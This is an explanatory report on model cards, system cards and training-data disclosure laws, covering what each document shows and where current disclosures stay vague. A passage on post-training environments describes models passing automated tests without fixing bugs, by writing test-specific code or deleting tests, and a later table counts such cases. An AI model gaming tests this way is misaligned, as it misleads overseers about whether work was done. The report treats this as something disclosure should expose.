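# Model cards for foundation models and their limits

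## What a model card is and who uses it

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model. It describes how the developer made the model, its intended uses, its test results and its known limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They presented it at a conference in January 2019, so people usually call it the 2019 proposal. They were thinking mainly of models that did one job, such as spotting smiles in photographs. Developers have since had to adapt the format for models that write, program and operate software.

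### Foundation models and benchmarks

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), introduced the term "foundation model" for a newer kind of model that learns from broad data and that people can use for many tasks its developer did not choose. The Stanford group chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as a base on which others build. Anything they build on it can inherit its flaws.

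Training has two broad stages. In the first, called pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts missing parts of an enormous body of text. Bommasani and colleagues give the example "I like ___ sprouts". The model predicts the missing word, then the training program compares the prediction with the real word and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights). Developers can use so much text because the correct answers are already in it, so nobody has to label anything.

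Post-training comes after this first stage and shapes how the model answers, refuses and acts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes both stages. The company pretrained the model on public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It then post-trained the model to be an assistant that behaves according to a written set of values. Two models with the same pretraining can still respond quite differently to the same request, so a card that covers only pretraining leaves out much of what a user will notice.

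A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, which lets people compare one model with another. The scores are less reliable than measurements of length or weight. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers, because a benchmark for "mathematical ability" measures an abstract quality indirectly, through questions that somebody judged to be a good sample of it. It cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which more than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition, and slightly under half offered no argument or evidence that they measured it. The problem gets worse as the claim gets broader. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) objected above all to treating a handful of popular benchmarks as measures of general ability. Anyone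 reading a model card needs to know what was in a test as well as what the model scored.

### The 2019 proposal

When Mitchell and colleagues were writing, people tended to find out about a model's failures by experiencing them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could learn very little about such failures from a model's documentation, if it had any.

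Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card as a record of one or two pages in nine sections. They wrote one for a smile detector as an example.

| Section | What it asks for | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence, contact address | Version 1, 2018, by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto; a neural network that learned face recognition first and smiles second |
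| Intended use | Main uses and users; out-of-scope uses | Adding cartoon smiles, describing photos to blind people, finding smiling photos; unsuitable for judging emotion |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could change the results; which of them the tests covered, and why | Age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity could all matter; the tests covered age and gender |
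| Metrics | Measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them; cut-off scores; uncertainty | Four error rates at a cut-off of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Which test data, why, and how the developer prepared it | The test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same detail if possible; if not, at least the spread of groups in the data | The training portion of CelebA |
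| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for factors in combination | Error rates by age, by gender and by the two together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on people's lives, possible harms and steps against them | The photos and labels concern public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, missing groups, further tests | No data on race or skin type; only two gender categories |

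Mitchell and colleagues did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training methods, and they accepted that training data might stay private. But they wanted test data to be public so that others could use it too, and to include hard cases along with typical ones. Even when a model was intended for a workplace where people are much alike, they wanted companies to test it on people outside that group too, such as children and the elderly.

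Developers are supposed to explain their choice of metrics in the metrics section because different errors matter to different people. The operator of a surveillance system wants few missed detections, while the people under surveillance want few false detections. Mitchell and colleagues recommended listing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developer had prioritized.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" puts the most emphasis on breaking down a model's results by group, because an average can hide a failure. A smile detector that makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 test photographs has an error rate of 5%. But if 50 of the photographs show older men and the detector gets 20 of those wrong, its error rate for older men is 40%, which the average doesn't show. Other industries had learned this late. Crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics were introduced only after researchers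 found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drugs tested only on men led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require trial results by age, race and gender.

Mitchell and colleagues used a court case to show why combinations of groups need their own figures. In 1976, Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost a lawsuit alleging that General Motors discriminated against Black women in hiring. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so separate tables of hires by sex and by race would have shown no problem. The smile detector had a milder version of this problem. When it classified a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for any other group, and separate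 figures for men and for older people would not have identified that group.

### Where foundation models strain the format

The nine sections suit a model with a single task. A smile detector outputs yes or no, each output is either right or wrong, and the test photographs can resemble those it will be used on. The same is more or less true of the other example from 2019, a classifier for toxic comments. A reader can use the error rates on such a card to make a fair guess at the error rate in a similar use.

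That guess is much harder to make with a foundation model. According to Bommasani and colleagues, developers used to report accuracy on one test set that they had held back from training, but a foundation model has no single task for such a set to represent. The developer can measure how well the model predicts the next word, which it learned to do in pretraining, but this is a loose guide to whether it will summarise a contract correctly. The developer can also adapt the model to a wide range of tasks and pool the results, but then it is hard to tell how much of the score comes from the model and how much from the adaptation. Developers also don't write tests for abilities they don't expect. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could take on a new task from a written description of it, an ability that nobody had specifically trained for or anticipated.

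Scoring is also harder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a language model can produce any text, so there is rarely one correct answer, and that qualities such as helpfulness and safety can conflict. Judging an answer also requires understanding language, so the grader (the person, classifier or AI model that scores the outputs) can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model.

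Of all the sections in a model card, the list of uses may be the one that foundation models weaken most. OpenAI's card for CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text, put facial recognition and other surveillance out of scope. But CLIP had also picked up detailed facial features in training, and Bommasani and colleagues observe that people can certainly repurpose it for recognising faces. OpenAI foresaw this use, but there will be others that a developer does not foresee.

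Developers have mostly responded by writing longer cards. The table of contents of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists sections up to page 210. This is consistent with the 2019 proposal, which presented its sections as a starting point and let developers define uses as broadly as they liked. The headings still work, but readers can no longer be sure how a card applies to their own use. For example, someone building a tool to summarise clinic letters may find many scores in 210 pages but none for letters like theirs.

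### Four documents for four things

A model card is one of several documents that each describe something different. A datasheet, for example, describes a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet explains why somebody made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is good for. If the data concern people, it should also state whether the data came directly from them and whether they knew about the collection, according to the list of questions in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025). A datasheet cannot show which models were later trained on the data. That belongs in the model card, and *AI data transparency* (2024) found no research on how often developers carry the information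 over.

A model card covers the model itself, while a system card covers the model together with the safeguards and tools that the developer releases with it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a common comparison in which the model is an engine that needs the rest of the car to go anywhere. The idea of a system card came from Meta in February 2022, in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* by Procope, Cheema and colleagues. The paper considered systems that rank posts for users, where several models, ordinary software and human reviewers all contribute to the ranking. A model card for each model would leave out how these parts work together, so the paper proposed an overview with a diagram, links to the individual model cards and a worked example.

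Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so a document about the weights alone would not distinguish between them. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these for vetted users. Anthropic's system card states which version each test used. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* similarly lists protections outside the image model, such as ChatGPT's refusal to write prompts for some kinds of picture.

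Developers don't use these names consistently. Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published system cards, Google published model cards and Microsoft published "transparency notes", with no common format. One correction listed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, changes "model card" to "system card" on a single page, but an entry from four days later refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card". It is safer to check what a document describes than to rely on its title.

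The fourth thing to describe is a particular deployment, meaning one organisation's use of a system on its own data and for its own purpose. The University of Göttingen's *AI Usage Cards vs System Cards* proposes a separate card for this, designed for researchers. A tool that is good at suggesting section headings may be bad at extracting data from clinical notes, and a journal's reviewer cannot learn from a system card which of the two the researcher used it for. A system card likewise does not show how a particular bank or hospital uses a tool, and no model developer can write that record for them.

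### What each reader needs

A downstream developer, who builds a product on someone else's model, needs details to act on. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Almost all had a card, though about a quarter had no field specifically on safety. Chae and colleagues objected more strongly to the cards' content. They argued that a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" is of little help without the test procedure, the failures observed and the conditions that triggered them, such as role-play or a long conversation. They also want cards to name the other models that shaped this one. A model trained on another model's outputs may have picked up its tendency to refuse requests from that model,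 and downstream developers usually cannot tell at present.

A risk manager has to estimate how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Sidhpurwala and colleagues go through a system card with this reader in mind. The out-of-scope uses show where the organisation could take on extra liability. Low accuracy on a topic makes failure more likely in any use that involves it. The known limitations suggest where to add a control, such as having a person check the output before anyone acts on it. This is a sensible way to read a card, but Sidhpurwala and colleagues work for Red Hat, a software vendor, and were proposing an extended card of their own, so their confidence that cards make risk management effective should be treated with some caution.

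Regulators need results that they can compare across developers and check. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that cards would help policymakers see how a system might fail people and what questions to ask about it. Current cards partly meet these needs. Anthropic, for example, discloses that it ran most of its evaluations in-house and that its figures for competitors' models generally come from those developers' published results or public leaderboards. But a card can only inform; it cannot set limits on use, as Chae and colleagues stress, or divide responsibility between the model's developer and those who build on it.

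People affected by a model are the hardest readers to serve. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell and colleagues listed them among a card's readers and imagined them using it to understand a model and seek a remedy. Procope and colleagues thought that end users would mainly want to know which of their data a system uses, for what purpose, and how to opt out. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), a later review, reports a concern that such documents suit practitioners and regulators better than affected people. Cards with two hundred pages of test results will not have eased that concern. Someone who has lost a job application to an automated screen wants to know who used the model and who can reverse the decision, and that information belongs in the record of the deployment.

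All of these readers depend on whoever wrote the card. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy rely on the integrity of its creators. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental. A developer can choose flattering tests or leave out an awkward group without writing anything false. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted other checks beside the card, including third-party audits and adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model fail. Outsiders have begun to examine the cards themselves. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable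 the cards are and does not set out to evaluate the models. Such a review can find vague or missing results, but an auditor has to rerun a test to find out whether its reported result is wrong.

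## Recording how the model was trained

Hardly anyone outside the company that made a model can look at its training data, although anyone with access to the model can test its answers. Readers therefore have to take the developer's word for almost everything in this part of a card, which developers have tended to keep short. *AI data transparency* scored 25 AI models involved in public controversies between 2022 and early 2024, using ten indicators from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. The models met two of the ten on average, and none came with information about data licences.

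Since then the EU and California have made some disclosure compulsory, so more records are available. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published a seven-page form under EU law, the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*. It illustrates both what a record can show and what a developer can leave vague.

### What a reader can infer from each item

Naming a model's data sources lets people trace faults discovered later. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, a public image collection, contained over a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material. The image generator Stable Diffusion had been trained on it. According to *AI data transparency*, the researchers pointed out that poor documentation made it hard to tell which other models had used the collection.

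The share of each source matters too. If a developer writes that the data "include" legal documents, those documents could be a tenth of the text or a thousandth, and someone building a contracts tool should test much more carefully if they are only a thousandth. For Astra, OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), including web content, reference works, technical documentation and source code, but does not give the share of each.

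OpenAI describes the languages in the same way, with "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages. A reader can infer that Astra is worth trying in Polish, but not how much worse it will be than in English. The percentage of training data in each language would help, although a small share doesn't prove that a model will fail in that language, because models carry over some of what they learn from one language to another.

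A model has no information about events after its training data ends, unless it can search or the user supplies documents. Readers can also use the cut-off date to check which benchmark questions were already public and could have leaked into training. But a single date can mislead. OpenAI states that "some data" for Astra was "collected no later than 6 August 2026", which doesn't quite rule out later data. OpenAI's own web crawl ended around May, so Astra's information about June and July must come from other sources and is probably patchier. A date for each main source would make this clear.

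If a developer filters every page with certain abusive words out of a model's training data, it will probably also remove pages where people discuss abuse or use those words harmlessly among themselves. A comment-moderation tool built on the model might then misjudge such conversations. To predict this, a reader needs to know the filtering rule and roughly how much it removed. OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, matching against known files and automatic classifiers, so a reader can't tell whether it applied any particular one to Astra's data.

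Models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, so their output can contain personal or copyrighted material. OpenAI says it filtered Astra's data to "reduce" personal information, so some probably remains. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on people's use of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, depending on their settings and opt-outs. A company whose staff use personal accounts for work should check those settings.

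Developers usually report training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations. For many language models, six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens is a fair estimate for pretraining. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risks. Chae and colleagues note that California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. The figure therefore helps readers work out which legal duties apply, but it is a weaker guide to a model's ability, because better data and methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation.

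The useful facts about post-training are which behaviour the developer rewarded and who judged it. If the raters liked confident answers, the model may have learned to sound confident when it is wrong. OpenAI reports that experienced professionals created examples of "real-world knowledge work" for Astra. A reader can conclude that OpenAI wanted the model to be good at such work, but can't tell which professions took part or what the professionals counted as a good result.

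A lot of post-training now happens in simulated tasks, or environments. For example, the developer gives the model a copy of a software project with a bug in it. The model edits the code, a program runs the project's tests, and the model earns a reward if they pass. Training then makes the actions that led to the reward more likely. But a model can pass the tests without fixing the bug. It can learn to write code that only works for the tests, or to delete them. A list of environments, with what earned a reward in each, would show readers which tasks the model was trained on and which shortcuts to look out for. OpenAI lists none for Astra, and the EU form has no box for them.

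### How other models enter the training

Other AI models can influence a new model in several ways. They can write synthetic training data, such as exercises with worked answers. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. In AI feedback, the model in training writes two or more answers and another model picks the best, often by following written principles. Training then makes the first model more likely to give answers like the chosen one, so it picks up the judging model's preferences even if it never trains on text that model wrote.

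The source of a refusal affects what can be done about it. If a model refuses to discuss a particular election because its developer trained it to, the developer can explain the rule and perhaps relax it. If the model inherited the refusal from another model, its developer may not know about it, and there may be others like it. Opinions can pass between models in the same way. Checking one model with another is also less reliable when both learned from the same third model, because they may agree only because they share its mistakes.

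Chae and colleagues call this "hidden heritage". Their proposed card puts it ahead of benchmark results because, they argue, nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which models influenced it. This may undervalue testing, since a downstream developer can measure refusals without knowing where they came from. But developers can't try every possible question, and knowing the name of an upstream model helps them decide where to start.

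Saying only that synthetic data was used is much less helpful. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists datasets "generated using synthetic distilled data" among the company's own. Readers can tell from this wording that the data came from a model, but they would need the model's name to look up its card or compare its answers. OpenAI does better for Astra by naming GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data. Someone who notices an odd refusal in Astra can try the same request on those three. If they all answer it, the refusal may still come from another model, because OpenAI also used "specialized internal and third-party models" that it doesn't name, including for safety training.

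### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a "general-purpose AI model", roughly what this report calls a foundation model, to publish a summary of the model's training content. This includes providers of open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers all stages of training, from pretraining to the last fine-tuning.

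California's law, usually called AB 2013 after the bill, is now section 3111 of the state's Civil Code. It requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve points for generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. Some systems used for security, aircraft and national defence are exempt.

| Item | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three ranges each for text, images, audio and video | Number of data points, in ranges if the developer likes |
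| Sources | Names of large public datasets; whether there is licensed data; the top 10% of web domains crawled, by amount of content | Sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| Languages | A description, especially of EU languages | Not on the list |
| Dates | Latest collection date; period of web crawling | Collection period; date of first use |
| Copyright | Steps to respect owners who opt out | Whether the data include protected material |
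| Personal data | Whether the developer trained on users' data, and from which products | Whether the data include personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Cleaning | Steps against illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market; information about any others | Whether the developer used it |
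| Computing power; rewarded tasks | Not on the form | Not on the list |

The biggest difference for anyone tracing refusals or opinions is in the row on synthetic data, where the European Commission explicitly includes distillation and AI feedback. If the model that generated the data isn't on the market, the provider may also have to describe that model's training data, so that nobody can avoid disclosure by passing data through an unreleased model first. But providers don't have to report AI models that they used only to clean or enrich data, so a model that chose which web pages to keep could have a large influence without appearing on the form.

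The EU duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Some of the questions concerned copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI's form from September 2026 still follows the 2025 template.

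Compliance is patchy. By early December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker kept by the Dublin research group AIAL, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one but had none that the group could find. The 46 included several versions of IBM's Granite, as well as models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Published summaries often leave the most specific questions unanswered. In August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, even though the template calls for them.

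AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no enforcement mechanism of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) says the state would probably rely on its general law against unfair competition to enforce it. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers have to comply in the meantime.

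### A thin record and a fuller one

OpenAI has responded to both laws, so its responses can be compared. For California, it published *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which covers all its systems in five short paragraphs. The summary describes the data as public, synthetic, or supplied by partners, users and trainers. The data amount to "trillions of tokens", may include copyrighted and personal material, and have been processed with "a variety of techniques" to improve performance. The summary doesn't distinguish one OpenAI model from another, so it doesn't help readers choose between them or decide what to test.

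In *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Goodwin predicts that many other developers will base their disclosures on those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Model cards can give just as little detail. The think tank Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* compared the training passages in OpenAI's card for GPT-5, Google's card for Gemini 3 and Mistral's technical documentation with the EU template, and found that none came close to the detail it requires.

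The EU summary for Astra is much more informative. It gives the types of data, the name of OpenAI's crawler (so that website owners can block it), the products that supplied user data and three of the models that supplied synthetic data. But AIAL gives it only a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and its vague answers help explain why. Where the template calls for a list of web domains, OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources". On whether it has licensed data from rightsholders, OpenAI ticks "Other" instead of yes or no, and describes "broad partnerships".

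Some of the answers are also unclear. Providers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data of that type. OpenAI names only Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and only for text, though it also ticks the boxes for public image, audio and video datasets. Either it used at least 34 public image datasets, none of them above 3%, or the list is incomplete. AIAL adds that Common Crawl comes in dated versions, so nobody can look up which pages OpenAI used without knowing the version. In the California text, OpenAI dates the start of its data collection to about 2018, but in the EU form it gives about March 2013 as the start of the crawl period, more than two years before the company existed. The earlier date may refer to the age of the pages, but OpenAI doesn't explain it in either document.

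Some records are fuller than this. AIAL gave its highest grades to small developers such as Pleias and to public projects such as the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus.

### Rewriting a vague entry

Suppose a card describes training as "public web data and human feedback". That description fits almost any language model, so it doesn't help a reader decide what to test. The table below shows how an imaginary developer might rewrite it, and how someone building a tool to summarise clinic letters, some in Polish, could use each line.

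| Rewritten entry | Tests to run |
|---|---|
| 12 trillion tokens of text: 75% web pages, 15% source code, 8% licensed books and journals, 2% synthetic. No patient records. | Summaries of real clinic letters, with clinicians checking for errors |
| 85% English, 0.3% Polish | The same letters in both languages, with separate error rates |
| Web pages up to March 2026, but few after December 2025 | Questions about drugs and guidelines that changed in 2026, to see whether the model admits ignorance or invents an answer |
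| We removed pages containing any of 400 abusive words. We kept health forums. | Toxicity tests, including harmless letters that mention assault or drug use; misinformation tests on popular health myths |
| We deleted phone numbers and email addresses but not names. | Attempts to extract private details about named people |
| 200 raters in the United States picked the more helpful and polite of two answers. | Prompts in which the user suggests a wrong diagnosis, to see whether the model politely agrees |
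| A model from another company, named here, judged answers on politics and safety. | The same sensitive questions to both models, comparing refusals and political slant |
| We rewarded the model for passing automated tests in 9,000 coding tasks, and used no tasks with long documents. | Long letters with an important detail in the middle |

The figure for Polish shows why numbers help. Polish made up only 0.3% of the training data, but that was still 36 billion tokens, probably enough for the model to write it fluently. Very little of that text would have been medical. Fluent mistakes are easy to miss, so the Polish summaries need a checker who reads Polish and knows medicine. Some of the tests also check the record. If the model can correctly describe events in June 2026 without searching, the recorded cut-off date is wrong.

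### Why developers hold back

The usual reason for withholding detail is trade secrecy. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI, in its lawsuit against California, called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public". xAI has since argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. It also objects that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak.

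California replies that the law asks only for general facts about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret that it would have to reveal. The judge who refused to suspend the law made a similar point, criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, sided with the state. It argued in a brief, summarised in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that people need accurate information about these systems and that the law doesn't seem to burden xAI unduly. But Popular AI notes that at the November hearing an appeal judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. That is a fair question, because the law doesn't define "high-level".

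Supporters of the law also point out that competitors are complying. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) mentions OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI's five paragraphs disclose so little that they could hardly harm anyone's business. AIAL's grades are stronger evidence, because they suggest that commercial developers can disclose more than OpenAI does. Aleph Alpha, a German company, got an A+ for transparency, and the chipmaker NVIDIA got a B for its main family of models, well ahead of several of the leading laboratories. However, companies that depend less on having the best model may also have less to lose by disclosing.

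Litigation is another reason, and perhaps a stronger one. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors recently brought three lawsuits over books allegedly pirated to train xAI's model Grok. A list of datasets could be evidence in such a case. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that OpenAI's copyright counsel urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the data, and pointed instead to the company's deals with news organisations. But one stated purpose of the EU summary is to help people enforce their rights, so the risk of a justified lawsuit is a poor reason for leaving things out of it.

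Detail can also help people misuse a model. Someone who knows which websites a developer crawls could plant text there for the next model to learn from, and someone with a full list of filter rules would know how to get past them. This is a good reason to keep the filter rules private, but it gives developers little reason to withhold languages, cut-off dates or the names of upstream models.

Ranges are one compromise, but they have to be narrow enough to be useful. The EU's top range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which would cover both a model trained on 11 trillion tokens and one trained on 110 trillion. Reporting the share of each language or type of source as a range would reveal less about a developer's training recipe than exact figures would, and would still help downstream developers decide where to test.

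Another option is to give the details only to regulators, as the EU already does with parts of its separate Model Documentation Form. A regulator could then check a public summary against a confidential one. But the AI Office doesn't check whether particular works are in the training data, so an author still wouldn't learn whether their work was used. For web content, the European Commission recommends that providers answer when a rightsholder asks whether they crawled a particular site. The author would then get an answer without the provider publishing the whole list, but the recommendation is voluntary.

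## Stating intended, unsuitable and prohibited uses

Developers often describe a model's uses in a short passage that makes different kinds of statements without distinguishing between them. If a developer writes that a model is "unsuitable for medical use", a clinic can't tell whether nobody has tested it on medical text, whether it did badly in a test, or whether the developer forbids medical use. The clinic could test an untested model itself, but a good result wouldn't entitle it to break the developer's rules.

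### Four kinds of statement, and foreseeable misuse

Intended uses are the tasks the developer built and tested the model for. If a developer builds a customer-service model for thirty languages but tests it in only four, the model card should list the other twenty-six as untested uses. Nobody can list every untested use of a foundation model, so the card should cover the ones readers are most likely to try.

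Readers need to know how the model fails at tasks it does badly, and under what conditions. A warning that the model "may struggle with long documents" is hard to act on. If the developer reports that the model missed one in five details in the middle of documents over 100 pages, a downstream developer can split the documents up.

Prohibited uses depend on what the developer will allow, which has little to do with the model's ability. For example, a developer may prohibit writing scam emails even if the model does it well. Developers usually put these rules in an acceptable use policy, which is separate from the model card.

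The 2019 proposal has a single heading for out-of-scope uses, where developers can mix untested uses with unsuitable ones. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The card has separate fields for discouraged or out-of-scope uses, known failures, and anything not tested enough. Chae and colleagues leave prohibitions to the acceptable use policy.

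A card should also cover foreseeable misuse, such as using CLIP for facial recognition, which OpenAI has warned about. The people most likely to misuse a model are likely to ignore a prohibition, so readers also need to know what people will probably try, what safeguards exist and how often testers got past them. The developer can give that rate without publishing the prompts that worked.

### What current cards provide

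Google DeepMind publishes cards for both open-weight and closed models. Its card for an open-weight model, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists intended uses ranging from poems and marketing copy to chatbots, summaries of research papers and language-learning tools. Google calls the list "not comprehensive" and says it covers uses that the model's creators considered during training and development. But they could have considered a use without testing it, and Google doesn't connect the uses to the card's benchmark scores. The listed limitations, such as trouble with sarcasm and outdated facts, would apply to almost any language model. Google warns that people can misuse such models to produce false or harmful text, but it names no unsuitable or prohibited use.

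Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) covers a closed model, which people can use only through Google's products and services. The suggested uses are software engineering, "complex knowledge workflows" and agent tasks, in which the model takes a series of actions such as editing files. For acceptable use, Google refers readers to *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), then to *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and finally the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Google lists the prohibited uses only in that last card, five cards back, where it also links to its full policy. People must not use the model to build systems that are dangerous or illegal, compromise security, engage in sexually explicit, violent or hateful activities, or mislead people.

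Readers who follow the same references for known limitations learn almost nothing new. The card for Gemini 3 Pro lists invented facts, occasional slowness and the date when the training data ends, all of which the newest card already covers. The test results for 3.8 Flash are more useful. They show that it did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 Flash on a measure of unsafe answers across several languages. Google's reviewers judged the losses they checked to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, but someone building a product in Polish would still want that result listed among the limitations.

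Developers can also remove uses from a model card without explanation. Google DeepMind listed "multi-week enterprise processes" as a use for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, but not for 3.7 Flash. A company that relied on the phrase can't tell whether Google found a problem or just changed the wording.

Anthropic is more specific about strengths in its online summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5, another closed model. It considers the model best at clearly defined routine work, debugging code and producing polished office files such as presentations. Under acceptable uses, the summary only links to Anthropic's usage policy. In 2024, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* named prohibited uses such as political campaigning, surveillance and decisions about employment or housing. A link keeps the rules up to date, but readers who don't follow it could miss a ban on the product they are building. A short,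 dated list of the main bans, with a link to the policy, would show readers those bans and still direct them to the current rules.

### Writing a usage scenario

AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* recommends that customers test any AI service on their own content for each use. They can do this more efficiently if the developer has described some uses in enough detail for them to see how their own use differs.

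A scenario for an intended use should start with one task and the person who will do it, including what they know about the subject. It should then describe the product, the language, the information the model receives and the tools it can operate. Next come the worst likely error, who would suffer and whether anyone could undo the damage. The scenario should also state who checks the output, what they compare it with, and whether they do so before it takes effect. It should end with the evidence, giving the model version, the number of test cases and the result. If the evidence doesn't cover the whole scenario, whoever writes the card should narrow the scenario until it does and move the rest to the untested uses.

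In the entry "general assistant; not for high-risk use", "general" excludes nothing, and readers will disagree about what is "high-risk". A hypothetical developer could replace the entry with these three scenarios, all for the same version of the model.

| | Customer emails | Clinic letters | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Customer-service staff at a furniture shop | Doctors | Programmers who know the code |
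| Task | Draft replies about deliveries and returns | Summarise letters from hospitals | Fix reported bugs |
| Setting | The shop's email program; the model sees the order and the returns policy | The patient record system; no internet access | A copy of the code; the model can edit files and run tests but can't reach live systems |
| Language | English | English | English instructions, Python code |
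| Stakes | A wrong refund or an annoyed customer | A missed change of medicine could harm a patient | A bad fix could lose data or let in an attacker |
| Human review | Staff read every draft before sending it | A doctor compares each summary with the letter before anyone relies on it | A second programmer checks each change before release |
| Evidence | 600 past emails: 24 drafts (4%) had a factual error | 400 letters: 12 summaries (3%) omitted or misstated a medicine | 300 past bugs: the model fixed 210 (70%); another 9 attempts passed the tests but left the bug in place |

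The model did slightly better on the letters than on the emails, but a wrong medicine is far more serious than a wrong delivery date. The error rate therefore means little without knowing how much harm an error could do. The clinic has to decide whether it can accept an error rate of 3%.

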